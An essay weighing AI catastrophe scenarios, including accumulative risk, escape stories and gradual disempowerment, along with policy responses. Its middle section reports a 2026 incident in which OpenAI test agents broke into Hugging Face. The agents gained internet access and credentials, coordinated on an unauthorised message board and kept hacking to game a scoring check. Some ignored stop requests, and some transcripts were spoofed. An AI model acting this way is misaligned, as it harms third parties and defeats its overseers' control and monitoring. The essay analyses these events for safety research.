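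Her example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society would have recovered from the blackout, but this one collapses.

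Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis in one region can spread to others, but it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent, since the connected world also produced vaccines and largely recovered.

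The 2040 scenario shares a weakness with the story of Sable. It needs many separate misfortunes, and each one makes the whole scenario less probable. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it doesn't show that either is probable. She calls for computer simulations to test the idea further.

Her distinction is easy to confuse with the one between AIs that start with many resources and AIs that start with few. The hundreds of millions of AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario start with enormous resources, yet their revolt would be decisive in her sense. So someone could give up stories about AIs that start with almost nothing and still expect the catastrophe to come as a single sudden event.

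### What OpenAI's agents had, and what they gained

The argument about equipped AI depends partly on what people have given to *deployed AI*, meaning AI already in use, inside its developer or outside, with the access and computing power its users have given it. So far, much of what they have given it is software work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Software development made up nearly half of the agents' activity through Anthropic's public interface, and other industries had barely begun to use them. This is far from an economy that runs without people, but the concentration in software still raises a security concern, because code that an agent writes for one company may end up running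 in many others.

In July 2026, a group of agents inside OpenAI showed how far agents can extend such access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products. Over several days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The table compares what the agents had before and after the break-in.

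| | What OpenAI had given the agents | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Isolated virtual computers, and a great deal of computation for reasoning | The ability to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers; administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |
| Connections | An internal service for installing software, but no open internet | Access to the internet |
| Allies | Many other agents, each with its own task and no permission to confer | A shared message board, where they divided up the work |
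| Information | The test problems | Login credentials, some private Hugging Face data |

About 1,200 agents used the message board, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack.

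The agents were trying to get a better test score. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the required answer, because they had found a way to cheat within hours. But they had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had reached the answer, so they kept breaking into things to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so these further break-ins did not raise their scores.

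A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do, which fits OpenAI's account. But some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is a small real example of the resource-seeking that Yudkowsky and others predicted, though the aim was only to pass a test.

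None of this was close to a takeover. The agents controlled some servers for some days, and people outside the two companies could carry on without noticing. The agents were still running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after an alarm about unusual activity. An AI that wanted lasting control would have needed to keep running after that. The agents also worked together poorly in some respects, and some ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work.

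The incident partly supports minimal-asset stories. The agents began without access to the open internet or permission to communicate, and they obtained both. This is evidence against the belief that an isolated computer will stay isolated because its owners intend it to. But the agents started with a large company's hardware, a very capable model, an internal service connected to the internet, and hundreds of potential partners that the company had set running beside them. That makes them more like Sable on its overnight run than the AI in the 2008 story. Neither of the two a fortiori arguments covers them, because they were neither superintelligent nor vast in number.

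This case also bears on whether AIs would cooperate. Karnofsky's critics expect plotting AIs to get caught, or to have too little in common to cooperate. These agents had different tasks but cooperated anyway, because sharing discoveries helped them all. They left messages where OpenAI's staff could find them, and an internal team noticed the message board in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the 5 July outage, which the agents had caused, didn't know what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the agents built another within days.

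That failure gives some support to the view that escape stories direct attention to the wrong place. The agents' technical skill mattered, but so did a common problem in large organisations, where information held by one team doesn't reach another that needs it. Stories about a brilliant AI escaping encourage managers to strengthen containment, but are less likely to prompt them to ask who reads the monitoring reports.

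The evidence about motives has limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that leaves out both the first message board and the agents' later move into OpenAI's own research cluster. noze notes that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so we can't assume the agents' written reasoning is a complete record of what they did.

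### Which way attention drifts

Many people answer both complaints by saying that nobody has to choose. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong writer goes further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support quite so general a rule, because they tested only one pair of worries and studied survey participants rather than government ministries.

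Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the harms existing AI does now can also make other existential risks worse. For example, a country where nobody trusts the news would find it harder to respond to an engineered pandemic, or to a real AI like Sable. On this view, work on disinformation also helps reduce the risk of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh likewise thinks it is a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate subjects.

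Christiano worries that ordinary harms draw attention away from the risks that sound strange, the opposite of what critics describe. In his 2022 response to Yudkowsky, he agreed that even when people think about accidents with AI, they tend to think of risks that seem more realistic and less "sci fi" but are much less likely to be existential. He thought this might not change until existing AI systems posed an existential risk.

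The limited evidence about the public fits Christiano's view better than that of Nature's editors. The Zurich participants rated immediate harms as more likely whatever they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. It also states that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. Advocates who follow this research will talk more about jobs and less about extinction. That may win more support, but Christiano worries that the supporters, and eventually the advocates, will come to think that jobs are the whole problem.

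Christiano's warning doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues claim could end in extinction. If they are right, it is an existential risk, however dull its early stages. Christiano has also written about the subject himself. His 2019 essay, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely and described a slow catastrophe in which machines pursue whatever people can measure. His warning does apply when people consider a harm like unemployment alone, as might happen at a conference on AI and the economy that opens with the question of who will control the world when nobody needs workers and closes with a proposal for retraining accountants.

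So the complaint about equipped AI is stronger than the complaint about present harms, because there are other routes to catastrophe, and an argument about what an AI could do from nothing can't be used to judge how dangerous those routes are. This reason has little to do with psychology, and no experiment has measured whether readers of minimal-asset stories neglect the other routes.

### What each picture would protect first

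Someone who mainly fears an escape will focus first on the AI and the systems that contain it. OpenAI did this in its response to the July incident, promising more isolated test computers, less internet access, tighter control over model weights, and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. For decisive risks in general, Kasirzadeh suggests central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it, and emergency plans.

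Containment doesn't address the risks from AI that people have chosen to use. To address gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues would first measure it, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major company decisions AI systems make. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems can own, tax the revenue AI generates, and make democratic institutions faster and stronger. They expect restrictions to be mostly a stopgap, because companies gain more by evading the rules as AI becomes more useful, and a country that held back alone might end up poorer and weaker than its rivals. Addressing accumulative risk would take something more like financial regulation, with separate bodies monitoring different sectors and sharing their findings.

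People who care most about present harms would start with other measures, such as tests for bias or rules against faked images. But some precautions help with everyone's concerns. For example, a company that knows what each of its AI agents can access, and has someone responsible for checking the alarms, is better protected against an AI escaping, a gradual loss of control and an ordinary data leak.

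Other precautions reduce one danger but increase another. A government agency with the power to inspect every datacentre might catch a runaway AI early, but it would also strengthen the state just when, according to Kulveit and colleagues, the state may be ceasing to need its citizens. OpenAI now says that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. People can't work that fast, so in practice AIs will have to watch other AIs, and a sensible defence against the next break-in will also give AI another job that people used to do.
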